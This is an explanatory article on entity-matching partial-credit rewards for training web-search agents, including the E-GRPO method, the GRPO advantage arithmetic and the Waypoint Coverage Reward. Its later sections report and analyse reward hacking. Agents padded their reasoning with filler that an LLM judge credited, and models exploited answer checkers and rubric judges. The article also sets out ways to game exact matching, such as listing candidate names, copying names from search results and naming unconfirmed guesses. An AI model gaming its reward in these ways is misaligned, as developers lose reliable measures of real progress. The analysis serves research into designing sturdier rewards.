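# Entity-matching rewards for deep-research agents: exact matching, paraphrase and reward hacking

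## What is an entity-matching reward, and why use one?

An entity-matching reward is a scoring rule for training language models that answer hard questions by searching the web. The developers hold a list of ground-truth entities, which are the people, places, events and other named things that a solver should come across on the way to the answer. When the model's final answer is wrong, a program checks which of these names appear in its reasoning and gives partial credit for them, so an attempt that got most of the way scores higher than one that got nowhere. Zhao, Li and colleagues proposed the rule in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025) as part of a training method called Entity-aware Group Relative Policy Optimization (E-GRPO), and presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

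### How a deep-research agent works

Deep-research agents are also called search agents or deep search agents, among other names. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen et al., 2025) describes a workflow in which a language model plans its queries, gathers and filters evidence, keeps track of what it has found and writes an answer that cites its sources. A deep-research agent chooses its next step after each result and may change course many times, whereas older retrieval systems follow a fixed routine of looking up passages in a prebuilt index and passing them to the model.

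Some deep-research agents write long reports. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this task from giving short answers to questions that have objective answers. Entity-matching rewards suit the short-answer task because they require someone to know the right answer, and the names that lead to it, in advance.

The agent works in a loop. It writes a thought, which is free text about what it has found and what it still needs, and then makes a tool call. It reads the tool's response along with the earlier text before writing its next thought. Zhao and colleagues give their agents two tools. The search tool returns ten results for each query, each with a title, snippet and URL. The visit tool opens a page and uses a second language model to extract whatever is relevant to the agent's stated goal. The loop ends when the agent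 writes a final answer or runs out of budget, which is 40 tool calls in their experiments. One complete attempt, from first thought to final answer, is called a rollout.

One of their examples shows the loop. The task is to name a European naval officer who led a polar expedition on a ship named after an Austrian admiral, later proposed an international scientific initiative and received a high honour from a British geographical society. The agent's first search finds the ship, the *Tegetthoff*. The agent then opens the encyclopedia page on the expedition, which names two leaders, Julius von Payer and Karl Weyprecht. It looks into Weyprecht's honours, reads his biography and, in the fifth round, correctly gives his name. The ground-truth entities for this question are "Tegetthoff", "International Polar Year" and "Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal".

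### Training on the final answer

Developers can train such an agent to imitate complete worked solutions. Li and colleagues object that this ties the agent to one way of breaking a problem down and teaches it little about failed tools or unpredictable search results. Reinforcement learning needs no worked solutions. The agent makes its own attempts, a reward function scores them, and training makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers usually do a short round of imitation before reinforcement learning to teach the agent the format and how to use its tools.

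The usual score is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Often another language model marks the agent's answer by comparing it with the recorded one. An outcome reward requires only a question, a correct answer and a reliable marker.

Most search agents learn from that score through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method the Chinese company DeepSeek developed in its work on mathematical reasoning. The agent attempts the same question several times, and GRPO judges each attempt only by how its score compares with the others. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, because of this comparison, developers using GRPO often collect many more attempts per question than they would with other methods.

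Suppose an agent makes eight attempts, or rollouts, and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each successful rollout an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. Every word in a rollout gets the same advantage, regardless of what it contributed, so training makes everything the agent wrote in the two successful rollouts more likely and everything it wrote in the other six less likely.

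Now suppose all eight attempts fail. Every reward equals the average of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the eight rollouts, despite all their searching and reading. The same happens when all eight succeed. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the strength of the training signal from a question equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is zero when all attempts get the same reward and largest when half of them succeed.

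When questions are hard, often every attempt in a group fails. An agent with a one-in-twenty chance of success on each independent attempt will fail all eight about 66% of the time. At one in ten, the figure is still 43%. Small agents can realistically face such odds. Before any reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter agent of Zhao and colleagues answered 5.7% of the questions in BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of hard-to-find information on the web. *EP-GRPO* (2026) says the problem occurs mainly early in training and on very difficult tasks. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups gave no signal at the worst point of training.

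*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of questions on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance. The correlation is strong, but it doesn't show which causes which, because a weaker model would also fail every attempt on more questions.

Many developers discard such groups. Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025) do so in *Beyond Ten Turns* when training their agent ASearcher. In *WebSailor*, Li, Zhang and Yin (2025) fill the empty places with copies of other questions from the same batch, which is two to three times faster than fetching new ones. Both methods reserve computer time for questions that provide a training signal, but they also remove the questions that the agent cannot yet answer at all, where it has the most to learn.

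### Near-misses

An outcome reward also gives every failure the same score. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent must name the director of a 1997 film, given only that its lead actor later won an Oscar for *The Revenant*. In one rollout, the agent identifies Leonardo DiCaprio and *Titanic* but names the wrong director. In another, it misunderstands the question and finds nothing. Both score 0, so GRPO treats the first rollout, a near-miss with mostly correct reasoning, the same as the second.

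If another attempt in the group succeeds, the near-miss's advantage becomes negative, and training makes the steps that found DiCaprio and *Titanic* less likely, along with the step that went wrong.

On the polar question, a second agent, trained with ordinary GRPO, found the *Tegetthoff* and the same two expedition leaders. It followed the wrong leader and, after six rounds, answered Julius von Payer. An outcome reward gives this rollout no credit, even though it came close to the right answer.

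Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tried to measure how often training punishes good steps. They had no record of which steps were correct, so they counted a step in a penalised rollout as likely correct if every document it retrieved had also turned up in a successful rollout on the same question. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, 43.97% of the penalised intermediate steps met that test. The share was higher in early rounds, where a later mistake can easily undo a good start. The test checks only what the agent retrieved, so it will count some steps where the agent found the right page but misread it. The questions were also easier than typical deep-research ones. Even if the true share is much lower, training still discourages many useful steps.

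Wu and colleagues also found that penalties outweighed encouragement for almost all of training. They suspect this imbalance contributes to the agents' eventual collapse into garbled or repetitive text. They conclude that the size of a penalty should depend on how much of the work was right, not that penalties should be removed, since the agent still has to learn from its failures.

Partial credit for names is one way to distinguish a near-miss from a complete failure. The near-miss gets a small positive reward and the complete failure gets none, so their advantages differ. A group in which every answer is wrong also provides a training signal if some of its rollouts found more of the names than others. If none of them found any, the group still provides no signal.

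### Where the names come from

Giving this credit requires knowing which names matter. For most questions, that would take extra research. But deep-research agents train largely on questions that a program has built from named entities, and the program can record those entities as it builds each question.

ASearcher's question-builder starts with a simple question and makes it harder step by step. Gao and colleagues give the example "When was Michael P. Hein born?" The first operation, injection, adds outside facts by replacing Hein's name with a description of him as the individual who, as County Executive of Ulster County, New York, let the Catskill Mountain Railroad continue operations between Kingston and Hurley. The second operation, fuzzing, makes a detail vaguer, so that "Catskill Mountain Railroad" becomes "a historic mountain railway". The answer is still Hein's date of birth, but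 the agent must now identify both the railway and the man to find it.

Gao and colleagues applied an average of 6.3 injections and 3.2 fuzzes to each of 14,107 starting questions, then kept up to three good versions of each, which left 25,624 questions. They checked that the answers followed from the recorded facts and removed questions that a strong model could answer without searching. When Zhao and colleagues build questions this way, they record every entity that the program selects or alters and use these as the ground-truth entities.

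The questions in SailorFog-QA, which Li, Zhang and Yin built for WebSailor, come from a graph of connected entities. A program picks a rare entity from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and searches the web for things connected with it. It adds these to the graph as points, then expands from a new or earlier point until the graph reaches a set size. A language model then writes a question about a sampled piece of the graph, with the clues made vague. An exact date might become "in the early 2010s", and a market share might become "less than 1%". The ground-truth entities are the points in the sampled piece.

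Both methods deliberately hide names. *OpenSeeker* (2026), which also builds its questions from graphs of entities, explains that agents will otherwise search for a telling keyword and skip the reasoning. *DeepDive* (2025) likewise takes random walks through a graph and has a language model obscure the result. Hiding names helps an entity-matching reward because an agent cannot earn much credit by copying names from the question and has to get them from a search or from memory.

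Until recently, developers kept the question and the answer for training and discarded the rest. Using the leftover names takes almost no extra resources, which is much of the idea's appeal. However, the list records the route the question-builder took, so an agent that reaches a defensible answer by another route may match few of the names. Li, Zhang and Yin acknowledge that some of their vaguer questions may have more than one valid answer.

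### Why not label each step by hand?

In mathematics and programming, developers often train a separate model to score each step of a solution, which requires many examples of scored steps. Zhao and colleagues consider this prohibitively expensive for web search, because the web is vast and keeps changing, and a single rollout may contain dozens of tool calls. They give no cost estimate, but their own training set-up has 1,000 questions, eight rollouts per question and up to 40 tool calls per rollout, so one pass through the data could produce 320,000 steps. The agent then changes and produces new steps.

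The labelling would also be hard. Li, Zhang and Yin report that human researchers could not solve the paper's questions within a typical two-hour limit, and a person who cannot solve a question will struggle to mark someone else's progress on it. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EG-GRPO*, add that a search step has no clear standard of correctness. It may find direct evidence, find an indirect clue or just rule something out.

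This argument applies to human labels, but not to cheaper ways of giving credit for each step. Luo and colleagues take the facts recorded when each question was built and have a language model find where in a rollout each fact first gains support, so their method can reward the step that found it. In a check on 320 questions, with eight rollouts each, the median successful rollout covered 41.97% of the facts and the median failed one covered 26.29%. E-GRPO is simpler and cruder than this method because it gives one score to the whole rollout.

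### False credit and missed credit

A name in the agent's reasoning is only a sign that the agent found something, and it can mislead in two ways. One is false credit, where a match counts even though the agent did not establish the entity. In the failed polar rollout, the phrase "Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal" appears once, as an example of the kind of honour the agent was about to look up. A program that searches for the exact phrase still counts it.

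Missed credit is the opposite error, where the agent established the entity but the matcher fails to count it. In its last thought, the successful agent wrote the medal's name in full and later wrote "RGS Founder's Medal". If it had used only the short form, an exact search would have missed the medal, even though the agent would have known just as much.

An agent can earn false credit by accident, but training can make it do so regularly. If a way of writing tends to earn credit, the agent will do more of it, whether or not it helps answer the question. Raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task is called reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues saw it in early experiments that used a language model as the matcher, where the agent learned to pad its thoughts with filler that the matcher accepted.

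A strict matcher, which accepts only the recorded name, is hard to satisfy with vague or padded text, but it gives no credit to an agent that found the right entity and wrote its name differently. A looser matcher credits more of these correct answers, but it also gives the agent more ways to earn credit without having found anything.

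## How is the reward calculated?

E-GRPO gives credit to a rollout with a wrong answer based on how many ground-truth entities its thoughts name, relative to the most named by any rollout in the group. The same reasoning can therefore earn more or less credit depending on how many entities the other rollouts name.

### From names to a reward

The calculation starts with the list of entities recorded for the question, all of which count equally. The reward in *Beyond Trajectory Rewards* (2026) instead weights each entity by how many links separate it from the answer in a graph.

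A program searches the agent's thoughts for each name on the list. A name counts only if it appears exactly as recorded in at least one thought. Repeating a name earns nothing more, and the order of the names doesn't matter. The program ignores names in search queries, tool responses and the final answer. Zhao and colleagues exclude tool responses because a search can return a name that the agent never takes in.

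Two divisions turn the count into a score:

match rate = entities matched ÷ entities on the list

normalised match rate = match rate ÷ highest match rate in the group

If no rollout in the group matches any entity, the normalised rate is 0 for all of them. The second division puts every question on the same scale from 0 to 1, since some questions are harder than others.

The reward for a rollout is then:

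- 1 if the final answer is correct
- α × normalised match rate if the final answer is wrong
- 0 if the rollout breaks the required format or exceeds the limit on length or tool calls

The number α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much partial credit is worth. Zhao and colleagues use 0.3, which worked best among the values they tried. A wrong answer can therefore earn at most 0.3, while a correct answer earns 1 even if the agent reached it without mentioning any name on the list.

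Zhao and colleagues illustrate the rule with the question about the director of the 1997 film. The list contains "Leonardo" and "Titanic". One rollout mentions both and correctly answers James Cameron, so it earns 1. Another mentions only Leonardo and answers Gus Van Sant. It has half as many of the listed names as the best rollout in the group, so it earns 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A third mentions neither, answers Baz Luhrmann and earns 0.

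The successful polar rollout mentioned all three entities, while the failed one mentioned "Tegetthoff" and the medal but never "International Polar Year". The two rollouts came from differently trained agents, but if they had belonged to the same group, the failed one's normalised rate would have been two thirds and its reward 0.2. Half of that reward would have been false credit for the medal.

Zhao and colleagues give a badly formatted rollout a reward of 0 because their agents have already learned the format by imitation. Rollouts that run too long also score 0, and that score counts towards the group's average and standard deviation, but unlike badly formatted ones, they aren't used to train the agent directly. In early experiments, training directly on overlong rollouts could make the agent collapse.

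An overlong rollout can still affect the others because its zero reward lowers the group's average, which raises their advantages. The formula also uses the highest match rate in the whole group, so a rollout that found every name and then ran out of budget would get zero reward but could reduce the credit other wrong rollouts get.

### From reward to advantage

E-GRPO calculates the advantage in the same way as ordinary GRPO:

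advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Only the rewards differ. For example, a question might have four entities and a group of four rollouts. One rollout is correct and mentions all four names, and the other three are wrong and mention three, one and none. The highest match rate is 1, so the second division changes nothing. The average reward is 0.325 and the standard deviation is about 0.398.

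| Rollout | Names matched | E-GRPO reward | E-GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 of 4 | 1 | +1.70 | +1.73 |
| Wrong | 3 of 4 | 0.225 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 1 of 4 | 0.075 | −0.63 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 0 of 4 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 |

The correct rollout gets almost the same encouragement under either method, so the main change is among the failures. Training still discourages the near-miss, but less than half as strongly as under GRPO, and it discourages the complete failure more strongly. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so a lighter penalty for one rollout must be offset by lower advantages for others.

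Some training programs calculate the standard deviation slightly differently. *CREDO* (2026), for example, uses the sample standard deviation and adds a millionth to it to avoid dividing by zero. In a group of four, this would multiply every advantage above by about 0.87 and leave their proportions the same.

In larger groups, a near-miss can get a positive advantage. Zhao and colleagues use groups of eight. Suppose one rollout is correct, one is wrong but mentions as many names as the correct one, and six are wrong and mention none. Under GRPO, the near-miss has an advantage of −0.38. Under E-GRPO, its reward of 0.3 is above the group's average of about 0.16, so its advantage is +0.41. Training then makes its text more likely, including the wrong answer.

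This can happen only when successes are rare. Once three of the eight rollouts succeed, the average reward is at least 0.375. No wrong rollout can get a reward that high, so every wrong rollout has a negative advantage.

In these mixed groups, alpha sets how far a near-miss's reward falls below a correct answer's. In the four-rollout example, raising alpha to 0.5 would make the near-miss's advantage 0, and a higher alpha would make it positive.

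### When every answer is wrong

Now suppose that all four rollouts fail and mention three, one, zero and zero of the four names. Ordinary GRPO would provide no learning signal from this group. Under E-GRPO, the highest match rate is 0.75, so the normalised rates are 1, one third, 0 and 0, and the rewards are 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. The average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.122, so the advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82.

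The best wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.63, almost as much as the correct answer got in the previous example, even though its reward is only 0.3. Lowering alpha would not reduce this advantage. With alpha at 0.03, the rewards would be 0.03, 0.01, 0 and 0. Their differences and their standard deviation would both be a tenth as large, so the advantages would be the same.

The algebra is short. When every answer is wrong, each reward is alpha times a normalised match rate, so alpha multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction:

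advantage = α × (normalised rate − average normalised rate) ÷ (α × standard deviation of the normalised rates)

Alpha cancels as long as it isn't zero. This follows from the published formulas, but Zhao and colleagues don't report it. If the training program adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation, the cancellation is very slightly inexact.

The cap of 0.3 therefore limits the reward for a wrong answer but not how strongly training encourages it. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, and one mentions a single name while the rest mention none, that rollout's advantage is +2.65, the same advantage GRPO gives the only correct answer in a group of eight. When half the rollouts in a group succeed, GRPO gives each correct answer only +1, so training can encourage a near-miss on a hard question more than a correct answer on an easier one.

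Penalties can be just as large. Suppose seven failed rollouts each mention all ten names on a list and the eighth mentions nine. The eighth gets −2.65 for missing one name.

This effect is much more limited when every reward is 0 or 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which studies models that recommend items to people, reports that with such rewards and groups of eight, dividing by the standard deviation stays within a factor of 1.51 of multiplying by a constant. With fractional rewards the factor can be far larger. A list of recommendations containing an item that only one of 40 people named can get the same advantage as a list containing an item that all 40 named. One of the models trained this way diverged, but another trained normally once the length of its lists was under control, so the extreme case need not be typical.

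### Does the cancellation matter in practice?

Two studies of other partial rewards suggest that it can. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, proves that the same cancellation occurs in any group where all attempts fail and the partial reward accounts for most of the differences between them. Wang trained agents on household tasks in a text-based game and gave them a small extra reward based on how well they predicted what they would see next. The agents became almost perfect at prediction and stopped completing the tasks. Cutting the extra reward to a tenth made no difference, but removing the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of agents trained without the extra reward.

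The amplification in that study was stronger than E-GRPO can produce. Wang's program compared up to about 200 individual steps at a time and gave some of them advantages of 5 to 9. E-GRPO compares whole rollouts in groups of eight, where no advantage can exceed about 2.65.

In *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, Yu (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics with a reward that deducted up to 0.3 for long answers. When every answer to a question was wrong, the shortest one got the highest reward. Over four runs, accuracy fell from about 72% to an average of 8%, and the answers shrank to a few words. When the training program ignored groups whose answers were all wrong or all right, accuracy rose to about 75%. In a single run that kept all the groups but did not divide by the standard deviation, accuracy stayed at about 72%.

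Yu deliberately chose the length penalty as a harmful example. Rewarding the longest wrong answer, or wrong answers in the right format, caused no collapse in single runs of 40 training steps. Yu suggests that partial rewards are most dangerous when the easiest way to earn them destroys the answer, as cutting it short does. Mentioning more names doesn't destroy the answer and is often a sign of real progress. Giving the best of several failed rollouts a large advantage is useful if it really found more than the others, but harmful if the match was false credit.

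Ignoring the groups in which every answer is wrong would prevent the problem, but learning from those groups is one of E-GRPO's two stated benefits. Removing the division by the standard deviation would prevent it while keeping those groups. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes this change in Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that also changes how answer length is handled. In the examples above, the best wrong answer in the failing group would then have an advantage of 0.2, and the correct answer in the mixed group would have 0.675. Alpha would again limit the advantages in the failing group, since halving it would halve them.

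### What the normalisation hides

Dividing by the highest match rate also cancels out the number of entities on the list. If a rollout matches three entities and the best rollout in its group matches four, its normalised rate is three quarters, whether the list has four entities or forty.

An entity that no rollout mentions therefore has no effect on the rewards. Zhao and colleagues count this as a strength because their lists may include an occasional irrelevant entity, which they argue every rollout is likely to miss.

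That holds only if every rollout misses it. The rollouts in the earlier failing group matched three, one, none and none. If one of the two complete failures happens to mention an irrelevant fifth name, its advantage rises from −0.82 to −0.23, the same as the rollout that found one relevant name. The other complete failure drops to −1.15.

Even an entity essential to answering the question has no effect on the reward if none of the agent's rollouts finds it. The best rollout in a failing group earns 0.3 whether it found one name out of ten or nine. The reward compares rollouts for the same question but doesn't measure how close any of them came to solving it.

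A name that every rollout mentions does change the rewards, and it makes them less effective at separating near-misses from worse failures. Such a name might appear in the question, or the first search might always turn it up. Adding one to the mixed group of four means that the rollouts match five, four, two and one of five names. The rewards for the wrong answers rise from 0.225, 0.075 and 0 to 0.24, 0.12 and 0.06, so the gap between the best and worst failure narrows from 0.225 to 0.18. The near-miss's advantage falls slightly, from −0.25 to −0.30, and the worst failure's rises from −0.82 to −0.78.

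When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards move closer together in the same way, but the advantages don't change. The extra name adds the same amount to every rollout's count, and GRPO removes this shared increase when it subtracts the average. The exception is a group containing a rollout with an error, because that rollout scores 0 whatever it mentions.

### The Waypoint Coverage Reward

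*Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula, but trains an agent on questions it writes itself. One language model is prompted separately as a Proposer, which writes the questions, and a Solver, which tries to answer them. The Waypoint Coverage Reward gives the Solver partial credit for wrong answers.

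Each question starts from a path through Wikidata. A program picks a starting entity, and a language model chooses which link to follow at each of three to seven steps. The last entity is the answer, and the earlier ones, including the starting point, are waypoints. The program also adds false trails that branch off the path to make the question harder, but the entities on them earn no credit.

A waypoint counts if its official Wikidata title appears as an exact string in the Solver's thoughts, in any order. As in E-GRPO, the program divides the share of waypoints found by the highest share in the group. The reward is:

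reward = correct + α × (1 − correct) × valid × normalised coverage

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and "valid" is 1 if the rollout follows the format and contains a readable answer. A right answer earns 1, and a valid wrong answer earns alpha times its normalised coverage. Wu, Liu and colleagues also set alpha to 0.3, but they use groups of five rollouts. Their advantage formula also divides by the standard deviation, so alpha cancels when all five answers are wrong.

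In one of their examples, the question asks which organisation keeps archival material on a physician and naturalist who joined an early American expedition. The path runs from Annis Field Dunbar to William Dunbar, the Dunbar and Hunter Expedition, George Hunter and the American Philosophical Society, which is the answer. The Solver finds William Dunbar, the expedition and Hunter, but answers with the National Anthropological Archives. It matches three of the four waypoints, so its coverage before normalisation is 0.75.

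The waypoint it missed, Annis Field Dunbar, was the start of the path, but the question never refers to her and a solver doesn't need to find her. If another rollout in the group had mentioned all four entities, this one would have earned 0.225. If three was the highest count in the group, it would have earned the full 0.3. In the second case, normalisation removes the penalty for missing an entity that should not have been on the list, as Zhao and colleagues hope it will.

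The two rewards differ most clearly in how they treat the answer. Wu, Liu and colleagues always exclude it from the waypoints, so a Solver that considers the right answer and then rejects it gets no credit for mentioning it. Zhao and colleagues have no rule against listing the answer, although the lists in the film and polar examples omit it.

Waypoints lie along a single path, while the entities for a SailorFog-QA question come from a graph that can branch, so a solver might need several of them independently. E-GRPO gives 0 to any rollout that breaks the format, but in the Waypoint Coverage formula an invalid rollout loses only its partial credit, so a rollout with the right answer in the wrong format would still score 1.

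Both rewards take little computation because they need only a text search. Wu, Liu and colleagues found that each round of thinking and searching took an average of 242 milliseconds with the Waypoint Coverage Reward, compared with 211 without it.

Self-play makes groups of attempts with no correct answer more important. If a question passes a check that it is answerable, the Proposer's reward is the share of the Solver's attempts that fail. This reward is highest when all five attempts fail, and in those groups only waypoint coverage distinguishes one attempt from another.

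## How can agents game the reward, and how far does exact matching prevent it?

Exact matching stops an agent from earning credit for text that contains none of the listed names, but it doesn't check why a name appears. An agent can still earn credit by listing candidates, copying names from search results or mentioning names as possibilities, without establishing anything about them.

### Filler that a judge accepted

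Zhao and colleagues report one case of gaming. In preliminary experiments, they used a language model to judge which ground-truth entities the agent had mentioned in its thoughts. The agent learned to pad its thoughts with phrases that sounded relevant to the question, and the judge gave partial credit for them even though they didn't contain the correct entities.

Their account of this is one sentence long. They don't name the judge or say how often it made the mistake, how many training runs showed the problem, or whether the agent's answers got worse. They also publish no training curves or examples of the filler. The observation shows that an agent can learn to fool such a judge, but not how quickly or whether a stronger judge would have prevented it.

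The reward formula makes padding easy to learn. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group fail and none mentions a listed entity. If the judge wrongly credits one padded rollout with one entity, that rollout gets the highest possible advantage, +2.65, and training makes everything in it more likely, including the padding.

Longer reasoning gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. For example, if a judge wrongly accepted a particular entity in 2% of thoughts, and its errors were independent, the agent would have about a 10% chance of false credit for that entity after five thoughts and about a 33% chance after twenty.

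With exact matching, padding never earns the first reward. The program checks for "Tegetthoff", so a paragraph about polar exploration without that word scores 0, no matter how long or plausible it is. All eight rollouts score 0, so the padded one gains no advantage. Repeating a correct name doesn't help either.

Exact matching also gives the agent no stock phrase to learn. A judge may over-reward the same wording on every question, so an agent that discovers this wording can use it everywhere. With exact matching, the listed names change with each question, so an agent trying to game the reward has to learn a general habit, such as mentioning more names.

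### Other judges that training exploited

Similar problems occur in other kinds of training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied programs and language models that check answers to mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers that hand-written rules accepted were correct, but the rules also rejected about 14% of correct answers because of differences in format. To recover these, Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck every answer that the rules rejected. Training with this combination raised the average score on mathematics tests to 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone.

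They then fine-tuned the same small model to be a better checker. On answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But the model being trained learned to exploit the improved checker, and its best score was only 55.6%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in such checkers, reports that from about step 450, the true quality of the answers fell while the reward rose.

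A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers therefore doesn't show how well it will hold up in training, where the agent writes new text and produces more of whatever the checker wrongly accepts. Language-model checkers that gave a verdict directly were harder to fool than those that wrote out their reasoning first, and Huang and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they trained with a direct-verdict checker.

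In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a model would learn to exploit first during training. For each kind of bad answer, they multiplied how often the model already produced it by how often the judge accepted it. The result, which they called exposure, measures how often the model will be rewarded for that kind of bad answer.

Lyu and colleagues did 36 main training runs with seven judges, and the model exploited the judge in 12 of them. In all 12, it first exploited the weakness with the highest exposure. The judge accepted that weakness more often than any other in only six of the 12. All 12 cases involved hard problems, which the original model had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. On these problems, an accepted bad answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, and its advantage was about 2.6 times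 what it would have been on an easy problem.

The model had only 1.5 billion parameters and almost never produced the bad answers on its own, so Lyu and colleagues first taught it to produce them occasionally, which made the experiment less realistic. Models without this preparation didn't exploit the judges within 300 steps.

A deep-research agent may not need any such preparation. Relevant-sounding filler is ordinary prose, which agents write all the time, so it could have high exposure even if the judge rarely accepts it. Deep-research questions are also hard, so false credit often occurs in a group with few other rewards. This is an inference from work on mathematics, but it fits what Zhao and colleagues saw.

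A better judge helps, but may not be enough to prevent reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges that scored answers against lists of criteria. The weaker one agreed with a reference panel on 76% to 82% of judgements and the stronger one on 92%. The model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training. However, the stronger judge still gave some credit that the panel rejected.

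Search agents have exploited judges too. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a test for agents, describes one that learned to fill an action with increasingly complex text until the judge made mistakes. Adding a check on style fixed the problem. In *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent that answers questions about images. A language model checks the agent's choice of queries and search results, but to avoid reward hacking, its verdicts affect the reward only when the final answer exactly matches the recorded one.

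### What exact matching leaves open

The match rate measures recall, the share of the listed names that the agent mentioned. It does not measure precision, the share of the names the agent mentioned that are on the list. The agent therefore gets credit for every listed name it mentions and no penalty for wrong ones.

An agent could game the reward by listing many candidates. Suppose a question has three ground-truth entities. One rollout mentions two of them and no other names, while another lists sixty candidates, including all three. If both give a wrong answer, the first earns 0.2 and the second earns the full 0.3, even though 57 of its 60 names were irrelevant.

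Listing names from memory would often be an inefficient way to game the reward. The agent doesn't see the list of entities, the question hides their names, and many of them are obscure. The agent would have to guess the exact wording too, and few agents would produce "Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal" by chance. A long list could also exceed the agent's context limit, which was 32,000 tokens (pieces of text) in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. A rollout that exceeded the limit scored 0.

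Search results are a better source of names, especially because the agent can send several queries at once. When Zhao and colleagues also counted names in tool responses, many more wrong rollouts had high match rates.

When the reward ignores tool responses, an agent no longer gets credit for names in them that it overlooked, but it can still copy names from a response into its next thought. If it writes a sentence listing every person and place in the results, all those names become eligible for credit. A string search can't distinguish this from careful note-taking, which the reward is supposed to encourage.

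The agent can also earn credit for a name without committing to it. A name counts if it appears in any thought, even if the agent later drops the idea. "I have confirmed that it was the *Tegetthoff*", "it might have been the *Tegetthoff*" and "it can't have been the *Tegetthoff*" all earn the same credit. Agents often have reason to write such sentences. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) found that a search agent trained only on final answers often guessed the identities of entities in the question without checking them.

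### False credit in the polar rollouts

A guess can easily earn credit, as the failed rollout on the polar question shows. It had two matches, but only one reflects something the agent had found. It would still earn 0.2 if the best rollout in its group contained all three names.

The agent did identify the ship. Its first search returned an encyclopedia entry that named the *Tegetthoff*. The agent correctly linked the ship to the expedition in its third thought and explained which admiral the ship was named after in its last.

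The Founder's Medal appears only in the fourth thought, where the agent plans to check Julius von Payer's biography for honours "such as" the Founder's Medal or the Patron's Medal. It later finds Payer in a list of the society's medallists and concludes that he won the Patron's Medal. The earlier mention still counts because the Founder's Medal is on the entity list.

The agent nearly matched the third name, "International Polar Year". When it opened the page about the expedition, it wrote in the tool call that it wanted to know whether the leader had proposed "a Polar Year or similar initiative". This didn't count because the program ignores tool calls and the phrase lacked the word "International". If the agent had written "such as the International Polar Year" in its thought instead, its reward would have risen from 0.2 to 0.3 without it finding anything new.

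Ordinary GRPO had never rewarded this agent for names, so it wasn't mentioning them to earn credit. Agents evidently mention unconfirmed names as a normal part of planning, and an entity-matching reward could reinforce this habit.

The successful agent, which Zhao and colleagues had trained with E-GRPO, did much the same. In its fourth thought, it lists what it still needs to confirm about Karl Weyprecht, including "whether he received" the Founder's Medal. That thought contains all three names in full, although the agent hadn't yet opened Weyprecht's biography. It later answered correctly, so the names didn't affect its reward. A wrong answer would have earned the full 0.3, provided no error had occurred, even if the agent had never confirmed the medal.

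Both mentions were sensible planning, but they become a problem when they determine which rollout training encourages. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group fail and all mention the *Tegetthoff*, but one also mentions the Founder's Medal as a guess. Solely because of that guess, it receives a reward of 0.3 while the others receive 0.15, which gives it an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38.

Zhao and colleagues saw the filler problem in their runs, but they don't report that training with exact matching made agents list names, copy them or speculate more. Those three routes are inferences from the scoring rule. Accuracy rose along with the match rate in their runs, which is some evidence against large-scale gaming. If an agent had learned only to mention more names, its match rate would rise without a comparable rise in accuracy.

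However, they don't say how many of the matched names the agents had actually established, so a smaller amount of gaming could have gone unnoticed. Their runs with the larger model were also short, at 80 steps, or 120 in an extended version. Training steps aren't directly comparable between studies, but the problem Huang and colleagues found appeared only after several hundred steps.

### Rewards for producing more

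Other recall-based rewards provide better evidence that listing could become a problem. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two responses and critique them in writing. They rewarded critiques for matching those written by people. At first they measured the match by recall, so a model earned a higher reward for covering more of the points people had made.

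The model learned to write far too many critiques. Its training reward rose, but its scores on independent tests fell. Entity matching is closely similar, because in both cases adding items can raise the score and irrelevant items don't lower it.

Recall had looked like a good choice before training. Wang and colleagues compared several measures on 49 examples they had labelled by hand. With the strongest language model doing the comparison, recall agreed with their labels 94% of the time. F1, which combines precision and recall, agreed 86% of the time when calculated on the same full set of critiques. As with the mathematics checkers, the measure that was more accurate on a fixed set of examples was easier to exploit.

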